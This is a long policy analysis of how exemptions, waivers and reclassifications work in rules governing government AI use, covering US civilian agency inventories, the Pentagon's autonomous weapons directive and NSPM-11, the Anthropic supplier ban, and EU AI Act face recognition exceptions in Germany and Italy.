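The combined inventory labels systems that an agency presumed to be high-impact and then found not to be. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 of them, about one for every four that remained high-impact. By that count, agencies made this finding at least a hundred times as often as they were known to have used a waiver.

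A large number of such findings does not by itself indicate abuse. A presumption is meant to be overinclusive so that someone has to review each case. The two systems that Energy reclassified were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The second is a general office assistant, so its original high-impact rating is surprising. Agencies also had little reason to correct an overcautious label until it had consequences for them, so a burst of corrections around the deadline could have been made in good faith.

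The overall share of risky systems is a poor guide. It fell from 16.5 percent of the inventory in 2024 to 12.3 percent in 2025, even though their number rose from 351 to 445. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 when it began including research projects, and only one of the 425 was high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14 percent.

Brookings tracked individual systems from 2024 to 2025 by matching more than 1,000 entries by agency and name. Of the 207 systems that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it, while eight other systems gained one. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices sort threats. This is a moderate loss of coverage. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

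Brookings' Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, pointed out that AI usually informs a person who then decides, which makes it hard to say what the principal basis was. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision process at all. But the 2024 memorandum also told agencies to look for a principal basis, so the wording can't fully explain the downgrades.

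Vought's list of presumed purposes covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. An official who thinks a system fails that test could therefore conclude that the presumption never applied and that nothing needs to be written down. Something like this may have happened at the Department of Health and Human Services, which was planning to have AI read scholarship applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". The department had flagged that system in 2024 but did not list it even as presumed high-impact in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

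The department labeled only two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, compared with 59 percent of the inventory at Veterans Affairs. None of the four systems it had flagged a year earlier still carried the label. One of the four dealt with reports about the safety of children released from government care, and in 2024 it was supposed to recommend which reports staff should read first. A very similar entry in 2025 lists only extracting facts and checking that forms are complete.

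If the department actually removed the ranking, the lower rating is probably right, and the rule may even have prompted a safer design. But if it removed only the sentence about ranking, a risky system was left without the safeguards. The public explanation is two sentences long, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained, and doesn't show which happened. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

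In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the government, gave advice that covered a whole category of AI rather than a single system. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that the office said AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably does not need the extra safeguards. Yet Vought's list of purposes presumed to need them includes "pre-employment screening" and hiring. The advice is reasonable for a program that checks whether an application is complete, but much less so for one that scores applicants. If agencies apply it broadly, it will work like a scope exclusion.

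### Strict waivers or cheaper exits

One explanation for the lack of waivers is that the clause works as its drafters hoped. The escape-clause theory predicts that people will seldom use an exemption that is burdensome to invoke, and a waiver requires a senior official to sign a public admission that a risky system lacks a safeguard. Veterans Affairs fits this explanation well, and so does Labor if its statement is accurate. Some of the safeguards are also flexible enough to make a waiver unnecessary. Agencies must offer appeals "when appropriate" and build in a fail-safe "when practicable", so an agency can comply on paper in cases where stricter wording would have forced it to seek a waiver.

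The other explanation is that agencies did not need waivers because they had easier options. In 2024 the easier option was an extension, and by 2026 it was reclassification, a pilot or an unfinished inventory. This explanation fits the EPA and the Department of Health and Human Services better. It also explains why the number of waivers stayed near zero under both memorandums, even though nine in ten covered systems had missed the first deadline.

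The chief AI officer's other duties make the second explanation more plausible. Vought tells these officers to promote "AI innovation, adoption, and governance", so the person who decides whether to waive a safeguard is also responsible for expanding AI use. Many also hold another post. At Homeland Security, for example, the chief information officer is also the chief AI officer. Vought also encourages agencies to let the official responsible for a system's results accept its risks.

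An officer who wants a system adopted can grant it a waiver, but accepting a colleague's finding that the system is not high-impact takes less work and attracts less attention. A conflict of interest could therefore produce very few waivers, so the low count isn't evidence that the officers are strict.

The record so far probably shows both compliance and erosion. Nearly half of all high-impact uses belong to one department that appears to have taken the deadline seriously, and most systems that agencies flagged in 2024 kept their label. Where coverage did shrink, the reason was the definition of high-impact use.

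Better records could help show whether agencies reclassified systems to correct honest mistakes or to avoid the rule. For every system that left the category, a researcher would need the date, the safeguards it lacked at the time, and any change in what it did. If agencies were correcting mistakes, the systems they reclassified should have lacked safeguards about as often as those they kept in the category. If they were avoiding the rule, reclassification should be concentrated among deployed systems that were about to miss the deadline. Records of refused waiver requests would also help, since a strict approver should have refused some requests or persuaded applicants to withdraw them. Start and end dates for pilots would show whether "limited duration" means months or years.

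Outsiders can't yet run these tests across the government. Some agencies don't give their systems permanent identification numbers, so Brookings had to match inventory entries by name. GAO also found incomplete or inaccurate data in the earlier inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies it examined.

A manageable first step would be to track the four systems that Veterans Affairs pulled back. The deadline will have worked if they return to service with the missing safeguards. But if the department brings them back as pilots, or says they were never high-impact, it will have avoided the rule without granting a waiver.

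## Military need as an exemption in US defence AI rules

The civilian AI rules exclude national security systems, which have their own rules. The oldest is Pentagon directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012. It requires senior officials to review certain weapons, and lets the deputy secretary of defense waive that review for "urgent military need". Nobody outside the government knows how often that has happened. Under a 2025 law, the Pentagon must tell Congress about each waiver, but many weapons can skip the review without a waiver.

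### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that news reports often suggest US policy does. The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not control each shot, and the government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the setting.

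An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the military fields the weapon, they must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

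Whether a weapon needs this review depends largely on who picks the target. A drone that flies to a valley and attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a target that an operator has selected. If an operator picks out one formation of tanks and the drone can attack only that formation, the drone is semi-autonomous. A drone that can work both ways needs the review.

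Four classes of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are "time-critical" or meant to overwhelm the defenses, provided they fire at equipment and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
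- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

Weapons under these scope exclusions are exempt only from the senior review and must still pass testing, legal review and the ordinary approval process. The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons.

When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, it widened the exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles and added one for defending uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* explains that the first exemption now covers networked defenses located away from what they protect. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the outlet that "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory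 could be said to defend the drone. Breaking Defense also noted that enemy tanks, which count as equipment, usually have people inside.

The original justification explains the first change reasonably well. A person may be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles, and the military increasingly spreads its defenses across a network. Mistakes are still a danger, as when Patriot missile launchers fired in error in 2003. The second change is harder to explain this way, because the exemption for uncrewed vehicles doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or overwhelming, and a drone can be lost without anyone dying. An operator must still be able to step in before the weapon does unacceptable damage, so the loss of protection may be small. But the original justification doesn't explain the broader wording, so this looks like exemption creep.

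### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews can ask the deputy secretary for a waiver, so one could request it while another still objected to the weapon. The deputy secretary outranks all four, and leaving the decision there is better than leaving it to a program manager. But the deputy secretary works for the same department and shares its interest in getting weapons to troops quickly.

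The directive doesn't define "urgent military need", set a standard of evidence, or require a substitute safeguard. Purchasing rules also define urgency loosely, but they at least don't let an agency claim the exemption when the urgency results from its own failure to plan. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes".

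The waiver removes the senior review and the list of things the reviewers must verify, but not the separate duties to test the weapon realistically, obtain a legal review and design it for human judgment. The deputy secretary can't waive those duties under this clause. Without the senior review, however, fewer senior people are in a position to notice if a program has met them badly.

The waiver also has no expiry date, and it is hard to see what effect one would have. Most exemptions suspend a continuing duty, which can resume when the exemption ends. This one removes the need for two decisions that officials would otherwise make before a weapon enters service, so a weapon fielded under a waiver could stay in use for decades without the waiver being renewed. If the military later modifies the weapon, however, the modified version needs senior review or another waiver, unless it falls into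 an exempt class. A weapon whose software changes every few months could therefore come back under the rule fairly soon.

### Why no weapon had needed review by 2019

In 2019, when the directive was more than six years old, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the characteristics that trigger a review, or that any weapon that did had received a waiver. The spokesperson's wording fits both explanations, since a weapon with a waiver isn't required to undergo the review.

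The first explanation seems more likely, because there may have been very little to review. The directive does not cover early research and field experiments, and in 2023 the military's most advanced autonomous projects, such as the Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, were still at that stage. Older automatic defenses, such as the Phalanx guns that protect warships from missiles, probably belong to an exempt class.

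The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offered a third explanation in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which argues that the review was so demanding that no part of the department had even tried to pass it. The paper treats this as perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigor, but the proof is weak because there would also be no submissions if every project could avoid review through an exempt class. To tell these two explanations apart, an outsider would need to know which projects officials had considered submitting and then redesigned, dropped or classified as exempt.

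The Pentagon has since stopped giving even that much information. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters whether any weapon had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). One senior expert said in August 2023 that the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified. The department was then trying to field thousands of cheap drones within two years under its Replicator program, although the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said these were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

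There is a decent case for keeping the names of weapons under review secret, since an enemy could learn from them what the United States is building. An enemy would probably learn much less from yearly totals of reviews, refusals and waivers. Without those totals, the exemption's refusal rate and the number of times it has been used are unknown.

### What Congress now learns

Congress has responded with three reporting duties in three successive defense bills. The first, in the fiscal 2024 bill, requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and explain why. The second requires a comprehensive yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

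The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defense secretary to notify congressional committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The requirement also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't end it by replacing 3000.09.

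The notice requirement is a real improvement, because somebody outside the department will have a list of waivers. Having to write down a reason and a duration, which the directive itself does not require, may also discourage weak requests. But the notice goes to a few committees, not the public, and it can arrive a month after the waiver, when troops may already be using the weapon. The committees also cannot reject the waiver. The record on emergency arms sales is discouraging, since Congress has received formal notices of them for decades without blocking one.

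Section 1061 also doesn't require notice when a weapon avoids senior review by an easier route than a waiver, such as belonging to an exempt class. Suppose the Pentagon fields ten new weapons that can choose their own targets. Seven belong to the exempt defensive classes, two pass senior review and one gets a waiver. Congress receives one notice under section 1061, although eight of the ten had no senior review. The yearly report may mention some of the seven exempt weapons, depending on how the department interprets "approval".

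The department should have records of those seven, because the directive requires its purchasing guidance to make officials document each finding that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. If the committees asked for a count of these findings along with the waivers, they could see whether waivers were few because officials showed restraint or because they readily classified weapons as exempt.

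The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would require the Defense Department by law to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Systems would also have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Much of this repeats existing policy, but a defense secretary could not rewrite a statute the way they can rewrite a directive, though "appropriate" would remain as flexible as before.

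### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but there was still no public sign of a revised directive in early December. The Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, but would have had to inform the defense committees within 30 days.

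CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the first time the directive has had a fixed schedule for revision. Annual review helps the directive keep up with fast-changing technology, but it also lets the department redraw the exempt classes every year. A weapon that once needed a waiver might then no longer need one.

The main dispute about the new version is where autonomy begins. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the present definitions, which distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who judges the target. That distinction was fairly clear when an operator looked at a radar screen and chose an aircraft. It is less clear if a program searches thousands of images and proposes 200 targets for an officer to confirm. The officer has formally selected every target, so the missile then fired is semi-autonomous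 and exempt, even though the officer may have had only a few seconds for each target and no independent way to check the program's suggestions.

The targeting program may fall outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but it could bring a lot of ordinary military software under a review designed for a small number of weapons. If three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to approve every update to a mapping program, the deputy secretary would probably soon grant waivers in bulk.

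Pressure on the review is likely to grow. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs under one headquarters by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo of 30 November that describes the project as "moving out with urgency". The planners want to build uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. If the department regards its whole drone program as urgent, a trigger of "urgent military need" can't separate exceptional cases from normal ones.

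### The 2024 waiver for national security AI

Most military and intelligence uses of AI involve no weapon. In October 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum covering these uses, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25. It required agencies to set up waivers that balanced protection against risk with the need to use AI for "critical agency missions and operations". An accompanying document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the detailed terms.

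The framework banned nine uses, including removing human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, it required safeguards that included a risk assessment, realistic testing and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards but not the bans.

One of the bans covered part of the gap in the weapons directive. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. The ban applied to software that advises the people who fire a weapon, even if it is not a weapon itself.

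The waiver was stricter than its civilian counterpart, though its grounds were much the same, with the addition of "exceptionally grave damage to national security". It lasted at most a year unless the officer renewed it, while a civilian waiver has no end date. The officer had to consult civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, and tell the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to publish a yearly count of waivers. If spy agencies could be required to publish that figure, secrecy is a poor reason for the Pentagon to withhold a similar total for weapon reviews.

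NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company may be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's approval. Section 3(b) lets agencies make exceptions to the duty to end those contracts for "mission-critical applications". This exemption looks like a successor to the old waiver, but it sets aside a quite different requirement.

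| | Weapons directive, 2023 | National security framework, 2024 (rescinded) | NSPM-11, section 3(b), 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the exemption sets aside | Senior review of a weapon | Safeguards for a high-impact use of AI | The duty to end a supplier's contract |
| Trigger | "Urgent military need" | Greater risk from complying, an impediment to critical operations, or grave damage to national security | The relationship is necessary for national security |
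| Approver | Deputy secretary of defense | Chief AI officer | Left to the agency's own process |
| Evidence | Not specified | Written finding based on a risk assessment | Not specified |
| Longest term | No limit | One year, renewable | One year; renewal not mentioned |
| Compensating safeguard | None required | None required | "Appropriate risk mitigation measures and enhanced oversight" |
| Who learns of it | Defense committees, within 30 days | National security adviser, within three days; the public, as a yearly count | Two White House advisers, within 30 days |

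The new exception has some good features. The agency head must personally report each use of it, and it is the only one of the three exceptions that requires a compensating safeguard. But the reports go only to the president's national security and science advisers, and NSPM-11 doesn't require agencies to tell Congress or publish a count of uses.

NSPM-11 left the rules on waiving safeguards to a new policy, also due within 90 days, and to a classified annex, so it is not yet clear what will happen to these waivers. The new policy should match the civilian rules as far as is appropriate. If it copies the civilian waiver exactly, national security agencies' waivers will no longer be limited to one year and will last until somebody withdraws them.

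The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, quickly condemned the change. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum still requires testing and forbids unlawful surveillance, but it drops the detail, including the nine bans and the list of uses that automatically counted as high-impact. Some of the banned conduct was already illegal, and other policies may cover more of it.

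This history fits poorly with the theory that exemptions protect strict rules. The 2024 framework had the kind of waiver the theory recommends, with a time limit and some burden on whoever used it, yet the whole framework lasted less than 20 months. A new president with different priorities is enough to explain the repeal, so the case is weak evidence about whether the waiver was well designed. But it suggests that a waiver offers limited protection to a rule that one person can repeal. The repeal also removed more protection than any single waiver could have.

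### The ban on Anthropic and its exemptions

The supplier rule in NSPM-11 followed a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

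According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Anthropic said it would not accept weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. That was stricter than the government's rule, which permits such weapons after senior review. Human Rights Watch also says a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. If so, the change wasn't complete, because in late March the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as part of the directive.

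The Pentagon held that a company is itself a security risk if it can influence a model the military already relies on. This concern is reasonable, because a commander can't plan an operation around software that a contractor might restrict halfway through. But the military could still accept some limits on use. The two sides could agree in advance on what a contract covers, and the company could give up any means of enforcing the limits remotely.

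The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products. Almost immediately, in a memo of 6 March 2026, it allowed exemptions, but only for "mission-critical activities" that had no viable alternative.

By June the exemption was broader than in the March memo. NSPM-11 names no company, but Breaking Defense read it as a message to the AI industry that the government wanted everyone except Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was nonetheless using Anthropic's advanced model Claude Mythos, and the memorandum allowed a waiver that would cover this use. Agencies may keep a supplier for "operational imperatives", testing, sharing intelligence about threats and other mission-critical work if they find the relationship necessary for national security. Section 3(b) doesn't repeat the March condition that no viable alternative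 exists. Some loosening may have been unavoidable because NSPM-11 covers many more agencies than the March memo, and the Pentagon could still apply the stricter test to its own requests.

The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that, under the supplier rule, a developer could not withdraw a model from military use on its own, even if it had safety concerns about that use. A company's limits on use are also a kind of deployment restriction, although a private one. The government removed that restriction by refusing to accept it, without needing an exemption.

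The courts have divided over the ban. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The rulings concern separate designations, so the first did not undo the second. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

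The phase-out of Anthropic's products ran to October 2026, and the BBC reported that they were still being used. Officials may have granted exemptions, the replacement work may have been unfinished, or some offices may have ignored the ban. Only the first explanation involves the exemption, and outsiders have no list of exemptions to check.

This exemption relaxed a contested ban on a supplier, not a rule that made AI safer to use, so it is poor evidence that safety rules erode. If anything, it kept in service a model whose maker wanted tighter limits than the government did. The case is much better evidence that dependence on a supplier erodes restrictions. The government had decided that the supplier was too risky to keep and had strong political reasons to show it was serious, but it still had to allow exemptions for work that it could not readily move to another company.

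The exemption also fits poorly with the reason for the ban. If the danger is that a company might disable or alter a model, that danger is greatest in mission-critical work, which the exemption covers. A few exemptions could therefore account for most of the risk. The Pentagon could answer that switching off a critical system tomorrow does certain harm, while a supplier's interference is only possible, and that extra oversight can reduce the risk for a year. That is a sound argument for a short exemption, but it weakens each time an agency reuses it.

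Whether the need for exemptions shrinks will depend mainly on whether substitutes are available, as it did with methyl bromide. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. Any exception granted when the memorandum took effect must end by June 2027. If agencies have moved the work to other models by then, the exemption will have given them time to find a replacement. If they grant a second year for the same work, the reports to the White House should explain why no other supplier could do it, but NSPM-11 doesn't require anyone to ask for that explanation.

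## Public security as an exemption in the EU AI Act and in police face recognition rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, barely covers military AI, but it bans police from using live face recognition in public except for a few serious purposes. Most of its exemptions are too new to show whether they will spread. San Francisco and New Orleans restricted police face recognition in 2019 and 2020, so their rules have a longer record. In New Orleans, the police reported a few approved searches while a much larger system operated outside the rules.

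### The national security exclusion

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the Act. The word "exclusively" is the main limit on this exclusion, so if an army lends its crowd-monitoring software to the police for a football match, the Act applies to that use.

Terrorism makes the boundary between policing and national security hard to draw. The Act lets police use live face recognition to prevent a terrorist attack if a judge approves. But governments also treat counter-terrorism as national security, in which case the Act requires no approval. Two agencies could therefore search for the same suspect with the same cameras under very different rules, though national constitutions and human rights law would still apply to both.

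The exclusion also affects the Act's ban on building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. *Drucksache 21/4759*, a paper from the German Bundestag, draws on advice from the parliament's researchers to list ways around that ban: building the database for national security, building it for a targeted investigation, using software that does not count as AI, or collecting voices or ways of walking instead of faces. Only the national security route is an exemption. The others depend on how the ban defines the practice, much as US agencies can avoid safeguards by finding that a system is not high-impact.

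### Exceptions to the ban on live identification

The ban on "real-time remote biometric identification" mainly concerns cameras that compare every passing face with a list of wanted people. It allows three exceptions:

- searching for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
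- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 33*, an explanatory passage of the Act, the four-year threshold helps ensure that the crime is serious enough. Police can't use any of the three exceptions until their country passes a law allowing it, and a country may adopt only some of them or none. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the exceptions narrow. Their purposes are narrow, but a search for one person still scans everyone who walks past the camera.

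Before using such a system, police must assess its effect on people's rights, register it in an EU database and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an urgent case, they can start before registering the system or getting approval, but they must request approval within 24 hours. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* has no similar exception for the rights assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 35* limits urgency to cases where getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible". If the judge or authority refuses, police must stop immediately and delete the data and the results.

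This emergency bypass is much stricter than the one for US arms sales, which needs no approval afterwards. The approver is outside the police, the deadline is short and a refusal has consequences. But a refusal the next day can't undo an arrest, so the Act also forbids police from relying on a match alone for any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person.

A related safeguard in Article 14 requires at least two trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest, nearly three years after the ban took effect, but governments can allow live searches now. Even once the duty applies, a country may drop the check for police if its law treats it as disproportionate.

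The Act should eventually let outsiders calculate how often judges refuse police requests, a figure that most of the exemptions examined so far lack. Police must notify two regulators of each use, and the regulators must tell the European Commission every year how many requests judges decided and with what result. No EU-wide total seems to be public yet.

Even a complete count of approvals would be a poor measure of how many people police had scanned. Suppose one approval covers a station for 30 days and 50,000 people pass the cameras each day. Police would make 1.5 million scans, and if the software wrongly flagged one face in 10,000, it would produce about 150 false alerts. Another approval, counted the same way, might cover a two-hour search in which 5,000 people pass the cameras, producing an average of 0.5 false alerts.

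### Self-assessment and temporary permission

For other risky uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Act mostly requires safeguards instead of banning the system. Article 6 lets the provider, usually the company that developed the system, decide that a listed use is not high-risk. The provider can do this if, for example, the system only does a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. A provider can't use this exemption for a system that profiles people.

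The provider must write down its assessment that the system is not high-risk and register the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed the provider's summary of its reasons from the registration entry. This was a compromise, because the Commission had proposed dropping registration altogether. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment. The public will see which condition the provider relied on but not its reasoning, and won't see entries for police and border systems, because those go in a non-public part of the database.

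Article 46 covers systems that a provider admits are high-risk. A national regulator may allow a specific system into use before the end of its conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. According to RGPD's *Article 46*, the reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. In an emergency, police or civil protection authorities can start using the system without permission and request it during or after the use.

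These triggers are broad, but the permission relaxes only the procedure, and the regulator must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. A US civilian agency, by contrast, can waive the safeguards themselves without outside approval.

The July amendment postponed many duties for high-risk AI because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It did not postpone the exemption in Article 46, which took effect in August 2026, sixteen months before any of the duties it can waive will apply.

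| Exemption | Who decides | Main limit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security exclusion, Article 2 | In practice, the government | The purpose must be exclusively military, defence or national security | In force since February 2025 |
| Exceptions for live identification, Article 5 | A judge or independent authority | Listed purposes, and a national law allowing them | In force since February 2025 |
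| Finding that a listed use is not high-risk, Article 6 | The provider | A written assessment and registration | Waits until 2 December 2027 |
| Temporary permission, Article 46 | The national regulator | A limited period, with possible objections from other countries | In force since August 2026, but the duties it relaxes start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

The postponement could have lasting effects because of a separate exemption for older systems. If a provider sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company could sell its hiring software to one customer in November 2027 and to a thousand more in 2029. Each sale would add to the number of units exempt from the duties, though no regulator would have granted a waiver.

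The exemption for older systems may do limited damage, because the full duties apply once a system's design changes significantly, and companies update most AI products often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption also does not affect the ban on live identification.

### How Germany and Italy have used the exceptions

Police use of face recognition can grow because officers invoke an existing exception more often, because legislators widen the exception, or because officers evade the rule. Evasion is an enforcement problem. An open vote to widen an exception or repeal a ban may greatly reduce protection, but it isn't exemption creep if legislators knew what they were choosing.

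Most of the recent growth in police face recognition in Europe has come from legislative votes. The German state of Hesse amended its police law in December 2024, and police in Frankfurt began a pilot of live face recognition near the main station in July 2025. The Greens in the state parliament asked Hesse's constitutional court to review the law. *Large-scale AI-supported video surveillance in Frankfurt city center*, by the civil liberties organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, describes a separate lawsuit that the group and an advice centre for sex workers filed that December.

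One of the cameras covers the street outside the centre. The claimants argue that clients will stay away if they think police can identify them at the door, though one purpose of the search power is to find victims of sexual exploitation. The police said they had blacked out the entrance in the camera's picture, but according to the claimants' written case, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), the police blacked out the wrong door.

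Hesse lets police start using face recognition without a court order when there is "danger in delay", which German courts accept if waiting would endanger the operation's success. The claimants say the EU's test is stricter. Suppose a judge could decide within an hour, and waiting would make it harder, but not impossible, for police to find the suspect. Police could probably start at once under the German test, but under the EU test they should wait, because they could still get approval first. If the claimants are right, Hesse's emergency exception is broader than the Act allows.

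The claimants also object that Hesse put the duty to report each use in an administrative instruction instead of the law, and let officers choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. The software can also search old recordings. Police say they don't use that function for live searches, but the claimants point out that the law doesn't stop them from starting to.

Hesse's lawyers replied that the number of applications and searches showed that police used the power carefully and sparingly. Rare use is relevant evidence, and it would be unfair to call a power abused when police seldom use it. But Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte answers that present restraint is weak evidence of future restraint, because the law allows far more than police have done. The surge in US Clean Air Act exemptions after decades of disuse supports that argument.

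In July 2026 the German parliament extended live face recognition to the federal police, who work at airports, intercity stations and near the borders. The governing parties added the clause only days before the vote, without a public hearing on it, according to DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026). The interior ministry argued in the Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 72-2* (2026) that people can't be free unless they can travel safely. Police unions hoped the law's new AI tools would ease staff shortages. Michael Kolain of the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy replied that live face recognition "more or less suspends anonymity in public spaces".

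Markus Thiel, a law professor at the German Police University, told DW that critics had a point about serious breaches of rights, but that police needed these tools and their use was acceptable if legislators wrote the rules well. That condition is a good reason to have held the hearing. Still, the vote was public and the EU had written its exceptions for governments to use, so the decision is poor evidence of creep and better evidence that legislators can widen a power without examining it closely.

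A Bundesrat document from June 2026, published by KriPoZ (2026), a German journal of criminal policy, proposes going further by giving the Federal Criminal Police a similar power to prevent international terrorism. It relies on the Act's exception for threats to life and terrorist attacks. Searches under that exception would still have to meet the Act's conditions, whereas a claim of national security might remove those conditions.

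In June 2026 Italian police used face recognition only on recorded images, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026). That month the government was drafting a decree to allow live identification in exceptional cases. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hi-tech rules* reported that the wider package would bring face recognition into stadiums, major events and preventive policing. Opposition parties protested outside the prime minister's office under the slogan "No to Italy's Big Brother", according to Eunews (2026), and on 30 July the lower house halted a vote on the plan.

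The criticism may have had some effect. According to *Italian AI Act decrees*, by the consultancy noze, the final version of the decree tightened the rules on biometric data and required a judicial authority to approve live identification in advance, for a limited period. Italy had switched its system on by 1 October, according to *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026). The first year of approvals and refusals will be better evidence of restraint than the decree's wording.

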